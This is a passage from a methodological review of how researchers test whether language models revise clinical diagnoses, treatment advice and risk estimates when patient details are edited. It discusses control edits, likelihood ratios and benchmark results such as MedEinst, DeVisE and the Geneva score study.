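| Calf edits | 43%, 48%, 41%, 47%, 46% | 45% | 25 points |
| Control edits | 67%, 58%, 66%, 70%, 59% | 64% | 6 points |

The corrected shift is 25 − 6 = 19 points. The original probability cancels out, since (70 − 45) − (70 − 64) = 64 − 45. If it was high by chance, that doesn't affect the result.

To estimate the uncertainty, the tester calculates the standard deviation of the five averages in each row and divides it by √5. This gives a standard error of 1.3 points for the calf edits and 2.3 for the control edits. The standard error of the difference is √(1.3² + 2.3²), or about 2.7 points. With only five wordings of each kind, the 95% interval extends about 2.4 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For the corrected shift of 19 points, the interval is about 12.5 to 25.5.

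The calculation uses five averages per row, one for each wording, rather than 100 separate answers, because all 20 answers to one wording share any quirk of that wording. Adding more wordings therefore usually helps more than adding more runs, which would measure each quirk more precisely without removing it.

Correcting for the controls would reduce a finding's raw shift of 8 points, which would otherwise look important, to 2 points. If the finding's wordings varied as much as those of the calf edits, the interval would run from about −4.5 to 8.5, which is compatible with no effect.

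The correction also changes the estimated weight of the evidence. A drop from 70% to 45% divides the odds by about 2.9, but a drop from 64% to 45% divides them by only 2.2. The 2.2 figure is the right one to compare with a likelihood ratio.

Shifts in probability must be averaged with their signs, because averaging only their sizes can hide a real effect. Suppose control edits move the probability up or down by 10 points at random, and editing a real finding does the same but also lowers it by a further 5 points. The edit to the real finding then produces a fall of 15 or a rise of 5. If direction is ignored, the average change is 10 points for both kinds of edit, so the finding seems to have no effect. With signs, the average fall is 5 points for the real finding and 0 for the controls.

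Counts of changed answers can also miss small effects, so the similar rates for gender swaps and rewordings don't prove that gender had no effect. *Compared to What?* therefore also uses a regression that estimates the direction of an effect. In a test on short biographies, the regression detected a clear gender bias in how models guessed people's occupations, which shows that control edits don't make every effect disappear.

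For a dataset, the tester can calculate the corrected shift for each case and average over the cases. The tester should estimate the uncertainty from the variation between cases, because several edits of the same case are not independent.

Control edits can correct only for the side effects they share with the real edit. Rewording a sentence is a poor control for deleting one, because it doesn't leave a gap. A better control is deleting an irrelevant sentence of similar length from a similar place. No control will correct for a leftover line about paracetamol, an impossible age or a memorised answer, so the tester has to look for these separately.

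### What a sound test reports

A reader can judge an edit test properly only if the report includes:

- the full original and edited cases, with every change marked, including related statements that the tester changed to keep the case consistent
- whether each edit deleted the finding, marked it as not recorded or stated that it was absent
- who or what wrote the edits, who checked them, and how many were faulty
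- the model version, the settings, the number of runs, and how much the answers to the unedited case varied
- the control edits, how closely they matched the real ones in type, length and position, and the shifts they produced
- when the tester chose the diagnosis to measure, and whether this was before or after seeing the model's answer
- the raw and corrected shifts with their signs and intervals, the number of different wordings, and how often the leading diagnosis changed
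- whether the cases were public before the model's training ended, with separate results for new cases if possible

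## Cases where the correct response to a change is known

If an edit leaves a model's diagnosis unchanged, the model may have ignored the finding, or the finding may not have mattered in that patient. A tester can't tell which from the probability shift. To call the model wrong, the tester must know the right answer for both versions of the case from a source other than the model. That answer comes from clinicians or guidelines in some tests, and from records of what later happened to the patient in others.

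A known answer usually determines which diagnosis should come first, or whether a risk should rise or fall, but not how large the shift should be. To judge its size, the tester needs either a likelihood ratio or a panel of doctors like those used in script concordance tests.

### Pairs of patients with different diagnoses

Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues (2026), in *MamaBench*, tested models on 217 pairs of cases about pregnancy, childbirth and childhood illness. A three-member medical team wrote every case from scratch, in the words of a patient or parent, so models are less likely to have memorised them than public exam questions. For each base case, the team changed as few details as possible to make a different diagnosis correct. The changes are of five kinds:

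- replacing one symptom with another
- making the illness more severe
- changing a risk factor
- changing the timing
- adding a second illness

They define diagnostic fixation as diagnosing the base case correctly and then repeating that diagnosis for the changed case, where it is wrong. They measure it with the Bias Trap Rate, the share of correctly diagnosed base cases for which the model gets the changed case wrong.

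| Model | Base case right | Both cases right | Bias Trap Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 54.8% | 27.2% | 50.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.0% | 45.6% | 40.0% |
| Nemotron 120B | 72.4% | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.4% | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0% | 60.8% | 25.8% |

A search step that looks up reference material on individual details of the case lowered Claude's rate to 20.3%.

The Bias Trap Rate is broader than the definition, because it counts any wrong answer to the changed case, including a diagnosis the model has not given before. GPT-4o with the search step got 167 base cases right and then failed the changed versions of 60 of them (35.9%). It got another 50 base cases wrong and failed the changed versions of 18 of those (36.0%). Its failure rate was almost the same whether or not it had got the base case right, so for this model the Bias Trap Rate is effectively the error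 rate on changed cases. The changed cases were harder than the base cases, but fixation is only one possible reason.

*MedEinst* introduced the Bias Trap Rate, which counts only answers that repeat the old diagnosis. Its 5,383 case pairs cover 49 diseases. GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the original cases correctly. For the changed versions of those cases, it kept the old diagnosis 52% of the time, switched to the right one 29% of the time and gave some other answer 19% of the time. Fixation therefore accounts for most of these errors. In more than 35% of GPT-5's errors, its written reasoning never mentioned the changed evidence.

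The right answers in *MedEinst* are less certain than the scoring implies, though. *MedEinst* deliberately uses patients for whom two diseases were almost equally probable in the source data. In the pair described earlier, where deep vein thrombosis replaces a collapsed lung in the history, the patient is a 22-year-old smoker with stabbing chest pain. The edit makes pulmonary embolism more likely, but the case still mentions his family history of collapsed lungs, so a doctor might reasonably still suspect one. Four physicians checked 1,500 pairs and accepted 96.1% of them. Even so, the test would count a model as fixated if it lowered its probability for a collapsed lung from 80% to 55%, although that model would have responded to the evidence.

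*MamaReason*, a follow-up to *MamaBench* by Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026), describes one of the expert-written pairs. The first newborn has Hirschsprung's disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. He is three days old, has passed no stool, has a tense, swollen abdomen and feeds poorly. The second has a meconium plug, a blockage by the first stool. He is two days old, has passed stool after mild treatment, has a soft abdomen and feeds well. A model that gets both right can tell these two patients apart, but at least four details differ, so the result can't show which details the model used.

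The follow-up also shows that an apparent failure to update can have other causes. The tested model, an adapted version of Gemma 4 31B, often reached its output limit before giving an answer, and it got both cases right in 45.2% of pairs. When the researchers had it complete the unfinished answers, the figure rose to 63.6%. Two clinicians reviewed 35 selected answers, 25 of which an automatic judge had marked wrong. One clinician disputed nine of those 25 verdicts, and the other disputed two.

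A model can also update its diagnosis too little while naming the right disease. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) released clinical data in stages. Of 307 diagnoses that were correct in the first round, 156 were no longer fully correct by the third. Most of these were still partly correct, because the models kept the right broad disease but missed details that later results revealed.

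None of these tests includes a score for clinicians on the same cases. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) does report one, for 100 questions designed to trigger a familiar but wrong answer. Physicians evidently miss decisive details too, since the five tested averaged 66%, compared with 52% for DeepSeek-R1, the best model tested.

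### Treatment advice that should change

*Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (Turk, 2026) tested six models on 224 cases from tumour boards, meetings where specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment. Turk wrote 12 edits and specified in advance how each should change a model's recommendations. For example, if an edit changes a breast tumour from HER2-positive to HER2-negative, the model should stop recommending trastuzumab and other drugs that target HER2.

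Another model then compares the recommendations before and after the edit. It gives a score of 1 for the specified change, 0.5 for a partial change or for acknowledging the edit without acting on it, and 0 for no change. The average is the Causal Sensitivity Score, which measures responsiveness to the edits.

The older Consensus Match Score measures coverage, meaning how well the recommendations for the unedited case match those of the specialists:

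coverage = 0.6 × share of strongly agreed treatments included + 0.2 × share of tacitly agreed treatments included + 0.15 × (1 − rate of rejected treatments) + 0.05 × plausibility of any extra treatments

A model that recommends the same standard drugs to everyone with pancreatic cancer could score well on coverage but zero on responsiveness. Grok 4.20 had the lowest coverage and the highest responsiveness, while GPT-5 ranked first on coverage and fourth on responsiveness. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.49, but with only six models this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36).

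Responsiveness depended much more on the kind of edit than on the model:

| Edit | Lowest model score | Highest model score |
|---|---|---|
| Add a treatment that has already failed | 58.2% | 86.8% |
| Reverse a tumour marker | 32.6% | 52.3% |
| Delete tumour markers | 22.5% | 40.6% |
| Add or remove an operation | 3.9% | 17.2% |

Turk calls the last row a universal safety blind spot, because the timing of treatment depends on whether the patient has had surgery. But many of the edits were faulty. Three medical professionals reviewed 49 of the results for surgery edits, and at least one of them flagged 29 as medically incoherent. Some edits added curative surgery to the chart of a patient whose cancer had already spread, and a model that sensibly ignored the entry scored zero.

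When removing an operation, the program could delete its entry but leave "post-op" in the notes of a later visit, much like the leftover line about paracetamol. A careful reader would conclude that the patient had had surgery and would keep the original advice.

Scores were still low on the 20 reviewed results that nobody flagged, but each model had only one to five of these. Turk also wrote the scoring rules without review by an oncologist. The low scores show that the models rarely made the changes Turk expected, but they don't show how often those changes would have been correct.

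In a second experiment, the models used a tool to read the chart one section at a time. On 100 surgery edits, five of the six models improved by 2.5 to 20.3 percentage points, and the best reached 27.3%. GPT-5.4 stayed at 5.0%, although it retrieved the surgical records about as often as the others. Turk suggests that GPT-5.4 had the information but didn't respond to it. The model might also have detected contradictions in the chart and kept its advice. The other models may have improved partly because the sections were shorter than a full chart, which typically ran to about 80,000 characters.

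Published drug safety rules, such as which drugs to avoid in old age or pregnancy, make the right answer clearer. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed patient details so that a rule started or stopped applying. Experts checked every question. On average, 28 models answered both versions correctly in only 20.0% of 89 pairs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 48.3%.

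Of the 28 models, 25 were worse at withdrawing a warning than at raising one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 62.0% of the time when a rule started to apply, but only 35.3% when a rule stopped applying. The models' explanations often mentioned the change, but their answers kept the old warning. The answer format may partly explain this gap. When a rule stops applying, the right option can be "None of the above", which GPT-6 Sol never chose in the rheumatology cases described earlier.

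Cho, Zhang and Chunara (2026), in *Do Clinical Models Change Treatment Decisions?*, found a similar weakness in six models that answered over 93% of medical exam questions correctly. When a new fact about the patient, such as an allergy or another illness, limited the choice of treatment, the models chose correctly only 62% to 69% of the time. The answer key came from a database of links between drugs and diseases, which may have missed some acceptable treatments.

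### Vital signs in hospital notes

With vital signs such as heart rate, a tester may know which way a prediction should move without knowing exactly what the prediction should be. In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) used the notes of 1,001 intensive-care patients from one Boston hospital. They also made a short template version of each note, with only the patient's age, gender, ethnicity and six vital signs. They changed one value at a time and asked eight models to predict whether the patient would die in hospital and how long the intensive-care stay would last.

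A scale based on clinical guidelines runs from −2 (very low) to +2 (very high), with 0 as normal, and severity is the distance from 0. If heart rate rises from 89 to 120, the patient goes from normal to very high, so the predicted risk of death should rise. The table shows the averages for edits to vital signs.

| | Full notes | Template notes |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death moved in the right direction | 67.1% | 87.9% |
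| Prediction of death or survival changed | 4.4% | 21.9% |
| Length of stay moved in the right direction | 65.2% | 81.0% |
| Predicted length category changed | 3.4% | 29.0% |

Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the other information in a full note dilutes the effect of the vital signs. Some dilution is reasonable, since one heart rate should matter less to a doctor who also knows the patient's history. A full note may also contradict the edit by still describing the original value in words, such as "regular heart rate". The lower figures for full notes therefore don't prove that the models reasoned worse.

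The direction score ignores the size of the change. On full notes, Meditron3-Phi4-14B moved its estimate of the risk of death in the right direction 69.8% of the time, but its prediction changed in only 0.6% of cases.

The scale can also make a sensible answer count as wrong, because it treats high and low values symmetrically. A systolic blood pressure of 85 has a severity of 1, and a pressure of 145 has a severity of 2. A model that lowers its estimate of the risk of death when the pressure rises from 85 to 145 is therefore counted as wrong, although low pressure is usually the greater worry in intensive care. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

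The test has no right answer for ethnicity and gender. Where the differences were significant, most models predicted longer stays for Black patients and shorter ones for white patients. Edits to demographic details changed the predicted length-of-stay category up to 23% of the time. The predictions therefore depend on these details, but the test can't show whether the models learned a prejudice, a real difference in hospital care, or both.

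### Patients followed through intensive care

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, used each patient's later outcome as the right answer. From the same hospital's records, they took 1,000 intensive-care patients who went on to need a ventilator and matched each with a patient of the same sex, similar age and same type of unit who did not need one. The model received each patient's data at up to four points in the first 24 hours. At each point, it estimated the risk of ventilation within the next 24 hours, once from the current data alone and once with its own previous assessment added.

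Adding the previous assessment made 46.2% of the estimates less accurate and 30.3% more accurate. All eight models tested showed the same tendency to varying degrees. But in the main model, Qwen3-8B, the previous assessment also raised the estimates by an average of 9.5 percentage points. Ventilation followed within 24 hours of at most half of the estimates, so a general rise would reduce accuracy more often than improve it, even if the model weighed the new evidence correctly.

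A patient's outcome also can't show whether a single risk estimate was right, because someone with a true 30% risk of needing a ventilator may still end up on one. Zeng and Zhang therefore ran two controlled experiments on Qwen3-8B. In the first, they kept the previous assessment fixed and made the patient's new breathing measurements better or worse by set amounts.

| Strength of change | Breaths per minute | Oxygen saturation | Oxygen supply | Rise in risk when worse | Fall in risk when better |
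|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 4 | 2 points | 1 L/min | 16.4 points | 11.7 points |
| Moderate | 8 | 4 points | 2 L/min | 30.9 points | 18.7 points |
| Strong | 14 | 7 points | 4 L/min | 45.2 points | 25.6 points |

The risk nearly always moved in the right direction, and it moved further when the evidence was stronger. In the control edits, repeating the old measurements moved the risk by only 0.7 points on average, and stating that there was nothing new didn't move it at all. This is good evidence that the model responded to the measurements and not just to extra text.

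The stronger response to worsening is less clearly a fault. A risk of 20% can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20, so Zeng and Zhang divided each change by the largest change possible in that direction. The imbalance then reversed slightly for subtle changes but remained for moderate and strong ones.

That correction introduces its own distortion. If equally strong evidence multiplies or divides the odds by 4, a risk of 80% rises to 94%, which is 71% of the way to 100%, or falls to 50%, which is 37.5% of the way to 0%. A model that weighs good and bad news equally would therefore seem to overreact to bad news when the starting risk is above 50%, and to good news when it is below 50%. The imbalance was largest in the patients with the lowest starting risks, so the distortion probably doesn't explain it.

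The measurements also have limits, and Zeng and Zhang didn't correct for them. Oxygen saturation can't exceed 100%, so if a patient starts at 97%, the strong worsening lowers saturation to 90%, while the strong improvement can add only 3 points. Similarly, a patient who receives no extra oxygen can't have it reduced. In such patients the worsening is stronger evidence than the improvement, and a doctor should respond to it more.

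The second experiment kept the patient's data fixed and changed only the risk stated in the previous assessment. Raising that risk from 10% to 90% increased the new estimate by an average of 26.2 points. In a similar experiment on the need for drugs that raise blood pressure, the increase was 24.5 points.

If the stated risk were a genuine pre-test probability based on separate information, a 26-point shift in the estimate would be too small. Going from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds by 81, while going from, say, 37% to 63% multiplies them by only about 3. But the researchers had made up the number and left the rest of the previous assessment blank, so the assessment contained no information about the patient and ideally wouldn't have changed the estimate. The prompt presented the number as the model's own earlier estimate, so the model couldn't have identified it as made up. The experiment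 shows that an earlier mistake can carry over into later estimates. Warning the model that the previous assessment might be wrong slightly reduced its effect, but made the estimates less accurate on average.

Both experiments used the same small model, which predicted which patients would need a ventilator only slightly better than chance. With only the current data, its AUROC was 0.545, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A stronger model might rely less on its earlier answer.

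### Changing the answer for the wrong reason

Suppose a model changes its diagnosis from collapsed lung to pulmonary embolism when deep vein thrombosis is added to the patient's history. It may have treated the old clot as a risk factor for a new one, or it may have learned only that the two terms often appear together. To tell which, the tester could write that a scan had ruled out deep vein thrombosis. A model that relies on the term alone would still switch to embolism.

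A model can pass some tests of direction with an even simpler shortcut, which is to treat every higher number as a sign of worse illness. It would respond correctly when the heart rate rises from 89 to 120 but wrongly when it rises from 35 to 70, so the tester needs both edits to detect the shortcut.

A model can also switch diagnoses correctly by luck. If it chooses at random between the two diagnoses in a pair, it will get both cases right a quarter of the time. Repeated runs would reveal this, but an explanation that mentions the edited finding would not, because a model can mention a finding without acting on it. In the drug safety test by Hou and colleagues, models often mentioned the change and then answered as if it hadn't happened.

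A stricter test adds the same finding to cases where it should affect the diagnosis differently. A previous deep vein thrombosis should raise the probability of embolism considerably in a breathless patient with a clear chest X-ray, but much less in one whose X-ray already shows a collapsed lung.

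## Whether the shifts match the clinical weight of a finding

A finding's published likelihood ratio is the factor by which the finding should multiply the odds of a disease. The tester compares this ratio with the model's odds for the case with the finding divided by the model's odds for the case without it. If the published ratio is 4 and the model's odds rise by a factor of 12, the model gives the finding too much weight.

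Comparing the shift in the model's odds with a finding's likelihood ratio works even when the model's starting probability is wrong, because the ratio multiplies whatever odds the model started with. But the model's number has to behave like a probability, and the token probabilities that Gao and colleagues measured did not.

### The right shift with the wrong weight

In the pneumonia problem from *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, a positive test raises the reference probability from 25–42% to 46–65%. Both the lower and upper ends of these ranges imply a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. At the lower ends, for example, the odds rise from 0.33 to 0.85. GPT-4's median estimate rose from 72% to 95%, multiplying the odds by 7.4, from 2.6 to 19.

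A tester who only subtracted probabilities would have missed the error, because GPT-4's estimate rose by 23 points and the reference values rise by 21 to 23. The shift matched because GPT-4 started much too high, where the same rise in points takes a much larger change in the odds.

The table gives the same calculation for three of the problems, using the medians for GPT-4 and for the 553 clinicians.

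| Positive test for | Ratio implied by the reference values | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 2.6 | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| Breast cancer | 15–33 | 8.6 | 19 |
| Cardiac ischaemia | 2–3 | 72 | 21 |

In the breast cancer problem, GPT-4 gave the test too little weight but still ended at 8%, within the reference range of 3–9%, because its starting estimate was too high. The clinicians gave the test about the right weight but ended at 50%, because they started at 5% when the right figure was below 0.3%. GPT-4's final estimate was therefore more accurate, even though the clinicians weighed the test better.

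These ratios are rough because a small change in a probability near 0% or 100% shifts the ratio a lot. If GPT-4 had answered 92% for pneumonia, which was within its usual range, instead of 95%, its ratio would have been 4.5.

GPT-4 also adjusted too much after a negative pneumonia test. Its odds of pneumonia fell to 0.13 of their starting value, when the reference values imply about 0.33. On the log-odds scale, its estimates moved roughly twice as far as they should have after both positive and negative results. The models that Zeng and Zhang tested on intensive-care patients instead shifted more after unfavorable findings than after favorable ones.

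In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave the same problems to o1-preview, a later OpenAI model. It did only modestly better than GPT-4 overall, but its estimates after the heart test were much closer to the reference values.

### How exact the standard is

Published likelihood ratios are also uncertain. De Alencar and colleagues list ratios for different kinds of chest pain, taken from a pooled analysis of earlier studies. Pain that spreads to both arms has a ratio of 2.6 (95% interval 1.8 to 3.7), and "typical" heart pain has a ratio of 1.9 (0.94 to 2.9). A ratio of 1 means that a finding is no evidence either way, so a model that ignored typical pain would still be consistent with the second interval.

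The two findings also change places depending on the edit:

| | Ratio if present | Ratio if absent | Expected fall in odds if deleted | Expected fall in odds if negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain spreads to both arms | 2.6 | 0.93 | ÷ 2.6 | ÷ 2.8 |
| Typical heart pain | 1.9 | 0.52 | ÷ 1.9 | ÷ 3.7 |

Most patients with a heart attack don't have pain in both arms, so its absence is only weak evidence against a heart attack, while the absence of typical pain is stronger evidence. A tester should therefore expect the arm pain to shift the model's diagnosis more than the typical pain does when findings are deleted, and less when they are negated.

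A published ratio usually describes a finding on its own, so a model may be right to give the finding less weight in a full case. For example, De Alencar and colleagues also list a ratio of 1.5 to 1.8 for pain that gets worse with exertion. But exertion is part of what makes heart pain typical, so it should add less than that ratio when the case already describes the pain as "typical".

The comparison is therefore fairest in a short case with one strong finding. When a case has several overlapping findings, a clinical score can be a better standard because its developers usually estimate the weights together.

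### All 384 patients of the Geneva score

The revised Geneva score uses seven yes-or-no findings and three heart-rate bands, which makes 2⁷ × 3 = 384 possible combinations. That is few enough to test them all, as Heston and Hwang did with Claude Opus 4.8.

They first listed the components of the score, without naming it, and asked the model to assign a weight to each. The model gave exactly the published points in all ten attempts. It did so ten more times when they described the findings in everyday language and in a different order.

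Then they asked the model to classify every patient, again without naming the score, both with and without a list of the absent findings. The table shows the model's classifications, averaged over two runs.

| Class by the Geneva score | Wording | Model: low | Model: intermediate | Model: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate (156 patients) | Absent findings listed | 62% | 38% | under 1% |
| | Only present findings listed | 27% | 62% | 11% |
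| High (217 patients) | Absent findings listed | 24% | 34% | 42% |
| | Only present findings listed | 1% | 37% | 61% |

Including the 11 low-risk patients, the model agreed with the score on 41.7% of patients when the prompt listed the absent findings and on 62.6% when it didn't. In nearly all of the disagreements, the model chose a lower class than the score gave.

So the model could recite the weights perfectly without applying them. Heston and Hwang had asked for a single word, but the model often wrote out a calculation, and some of these calculations show where it went wrong. It named a Geneva score in 91% of the answers with a calculation. When it also gave a total, the total was correct in 92% of cases with only the present findings listed, but in 53% with the absent findings listed. A doctor who read "by the revised Geneva score" in such an explanation would have little reason to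 suspect the sum. Most answers gave no total, though, so nobody knows how the model reached them.

### What the full set adds

For each yes-or-no finding, the 384 patients include 192 pairs who differ only in that finding. Having many pairs matters because a finding's effect depends on the rest of the case. Recent surgery adds 2 points, which changes the Geneva class in only 44 of its 192 pairs. The woman with the swollen calf has 16 points, and removing the surgery leaves her with 14, which is still high risk. A tester who edited only her case and looked only at the class would see no effect, even if the model followed the score perfectly.

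The full set can also show whether a model is using different weights or is inconsistent. A model might reasonably give surgery 3 points instead of 2, but if every finding is a risk factor, an extra one cannot lower a patient's class under any set of weights. Heston and Hwang checked all 12,738 pairs in which one patient had all of the other's findings and at least one more. The model put the patient with more findings in a lower class in 2.3% to 3.3% of these pairs.

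Heston and Hwang conclude that the model contradicted itself when it placed the sicker patient of a pair in the lower class, but chance could account for this. When they repeated the identical prompt, about a quarter of the patients changed class, and that much variation will sometimes reverse a pair. They could have checked whether the same pairs were reversed in both runs.

Another comparison used patients with equal scores. For example, a patient whose only finding is a heart rate of 104 gets 5 points, and so does a patient over 65 with cancer, recent surgery and a normal heart rate. When the model put two patients with equal scores in different classes, it usually gave the lower class to the one with more absent findings. This happened in about 62% of these pairs when the prompt listed the absent findings, and in 70% to 75% when it didn't.

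Heston and Hwang connect this result to language models' difficulty with negatives. But the imbalance was larger in the prompt that didn't list the negatives. A simpler explanation is that the model partly counts the risk factors instead of weighing them, so three small ones affect its answer more than one large one.

The study has limits as a test of clinical weight. The model chose between three classes, so its underlying estimate could change a lot without changing its answer. The study also counts every combination of findings equally, however rare it is in real patients. The Geneva score is only an estimate of risk, and the study has no patient outcomes, so Heston and Hwang can show that the model disagreed with the score but not that it was wrong about the patients.

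### Doctors as the standard

Most findings have neither a good likelihood ratio nor a place in a clinical score. Medical schools have long dealt with this by using script concordance testing. The student reads a short case and a possible diagnosis, then gets a new piece of information and rates how it changes the likelihood of that diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely). A panel of experienced doctors answers the same questions, and their answers become the standard.

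An item about the woman with the swollen calf might say that she has taken a blood thinner every day since her operation. Suppose ten doctors rate the effect on pulmonary embolism:

| Answer | Doctors who chose it | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50 |
| −1 | 6 | 6 ÷ 6 = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 ÷ 6 = 0.17 |
| +1 or +2 | 0 | 0 |

The most popular answer gets full credit, and each of the others gets credit in proportion to its votes.

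In *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (2025), Liam McCoy and colleagues collected 750 such items, some about treatment decisions. The items came from ten datasets, nine previously unreleased, which lowers the risk that models had memorised the answers. They compared the models' results with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 fully trained physicians.

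The published version covers ten models. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary of it, gives these scores:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

Models matched or beat the students on several of the exams, but did worse than senior residents and fully trained physicians. Training a model to reason before answering didn't reliably help. The best model had such training, but so did the three that scored below GPT-4o.

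Jiang and colleagues note in their review that the models chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely. In the invented item, a model that answers −2 gets the direction right but loses half the credit. A low score can therefore come from updating too strongly, as GPT-4 also did with the pneumonia test. Choosing 0 too rarely is a separate fault. According to ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* (2025), models tried to find meaning in irrelevant facts that experienced doctors quickly ignored.

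Doctors on a panel disagree, so there may be no right answer. Partial credit deals with this by accepting a range of answers and giving more credit to the more popular ones. This works well when the doctors agree on the direction of a shift and differ only on its size, but badly when five choose −1 and five choose +1, because both contradictory answers get full credit.

The standard also depends on who is on the panel. Peyrony, Hutin and colleagues (2020) studied this for human students in *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students*. The size of the panel matters too. Jiang and colleagues describe a benchmark of 787 similar items, drawn from emergency department notes, with 2,555 physician annotations, or about three per item. With three doctors, a single vote can decide whether an answer gets half credit or none.

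Script concordance also records the model's rating of how much a new fact should change the diagnosis, whereas an edit test measures how much the model's own probability changes. A model might rate the fact +2 and then raise its estimate by only 3 points. A tester could easily run both on the same items.

In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) have since run newer models on the test's public items, as part of a comparison of 61 models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first across the 19 tests with automatically checkable answers, followed by GPT-5.1. But most of the 19 measure other things, such as medical knowledge and arithmetic, so the overall ranking is weak evidence of how well these models revise a diagnosis.

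### Weighing evidence as it arrives

Another prediction from likelihood ratios can be tested without published values. If a doctor learns the same facts in a different order, the final probability should be the same, because the ratios are multiplied and 4 × 2 equals 2 × 4. This holds even for findings that overlap, provided that the weight given to each one takes into account the findings before it.

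Feng and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with their 1,050 cases, which reveal the evidence bit by bit and offer ten possible diagnoses. They marked the point in each case where the evidence rules out all but one diagnosis. They call it evidence-value misalignment when a model commits to a diagnosis before that point or keeps waiting after it.

They then shuffled the evidence before that point. When the model waited long enough in both versions, its probabilities for the ten diagnoses were nearly identical. The average difference was between 0.009 and 0.044, depending on the model, where 0 means no difference. But the outcome changed in 29% to 53% of comparisons, because the model either chose a different diagnosis or answered in only one version.

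Much of this probably comes from when the models stop. A model that commits to a diagnosis after five items will have seen five different items if someone shuffles the case, and it may reasonably choose a different disease. Feng and colleagues also built a control program that supplies reference knowledge and makes the model wait until a second check confirms the evidence. With it, changes of diagnosis after shuffling fell from 28–45% to less than 5% in all five models they tried.

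Answering too early also lowered accuracy. When Feng and colleagues blocked early answers, accuracy in the affected cases rose by 30 to 48 percentage points. But waiting too long can lower accuracy just as much. Claude Opus 4.8 gave no answer in 60% of cases, which limited its accuracy to 34%. With the control program, its accuracy reached 85%.

They tested the weight of evidence more directly in 318 cases by adding a finding that pointed to a wrong diagnosis. Each finding had a strong and a weak version, matched in type, format and position. The weak version is a better control than an irrelevant sentence because it differs from the strong one only in the strength of the evidence. The strong version lowered accuracy by up to 26.7 points more than the weak one, and some of the added belief in the wrong diagnosis remained after all the genuine evidence had arrived.

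Some of that belief is justified, however, because a finding that supports a disease should raise its probability even if the patient turns out to have something else. Without a likelihood ratio for each finding, we can't tell how much of the increase was excessive. The clearest errors were shifts caused by a misleading finding that arrived after the evidence had already ruled out the wrong diagnosis, when it should have had no effect.

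The point at which the evidence becomes sufficient is also uncertain. Three language models marked it, Feng and colleagues kept only the cases on which all three agreed, and people reviewed only some of the results. The standard for sufficiency is also very strict, whereas in practice doctors often treat a patient long before they have ruled out every alternative.

### When a correct shift changes nothing

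Doctors act when a disease is probable enough that acting should do more good than harm. If p is the probability of the disease, treatment is worthwhile when

p × benefit to a patient who has the disease > (1 − p) × harm to a patient who doesn't

The two sides are equal at the decision threshold:

threshold = harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. If the harm is three times the benefit, the threshold is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. De Alencar and colleagues use the 10% threshold for angiography, which shows the heart's arteries and lets doctors open a blocked one straight away. If angiography isn't available, they would give a clot-dissolving drug only above 75%, because it can cause serious bleeding. They set both thresholds by judgement, guided by a fuller formula that also includes the risks and errors of testing.

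One of their patients was a 75-year-old man with crushing chest pain. After his first blood test, the probability of a blocked artery was 46%. A completely normal ECG lowered it to 17%. A model whose estimate fell by the same 29 points would have weighed the ECG correctly. But 17% is still above the 10% threshold for angiography, so the man needed the procedure with or without the normal ECG. He turned out to have a completely blocked artery.

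The 17-year-old boy from the same paper had a probability of 9.2% after his ECG, just below the threshold. Suppose his notes had also said that the pain spread to his left arm. That finding has a likelihood ratio of only 1.3, so it would have raised the probability to 11.6%. A shift of 2.4 points is easy to dismiss as noise, but this one crosses the threshold for a disease that can kill. (The real boy didn't have urgent angiography. Five days later, it showed a complete blockage.)

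The normal ECG shifts the diagnosis far more than the arm pain does, whether the shift is measured in probability or odds, but only the arm pain changes what the doctors should do.

Counting crossed thresholds is also an imperfect measure. Acting and waiting are equally good at exactly 10%, so acting just above 10% gains little. We can calculate the gain from the same formula. If an unnecessary angiogram does 1 unit of harm, a necessary one brings 9 units of benefit. The table adds a third patient, a 40-year-old woman whose ECG showed a pattern typical of a blocked artery.

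| Finding | Probability | Does the decision change? | Expected gain from the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal ECG, man of 75 | 46% → 17% | No | 0 |
| Pain in the left arm, boy of 17 (invented) | 9.2% → 11.6% | Yes | 0.116 × 9 − 0.884 × 1 = 0.16 |
| Abnormal ECG, woman of 40 | 2.6% → 27% | Yes | 0.27 × 9 − 0.73 × 1 = 1.70 |

The woman's ECG is worth about ten times as much as the boy's arm pain, although both reverse the decision. A tester could rank findings this way to identify the ones a model must not get wrong. The ranking depends on the values someone assigns to benefit and harm, which cannot be derived from the model or the likelihood ratio.

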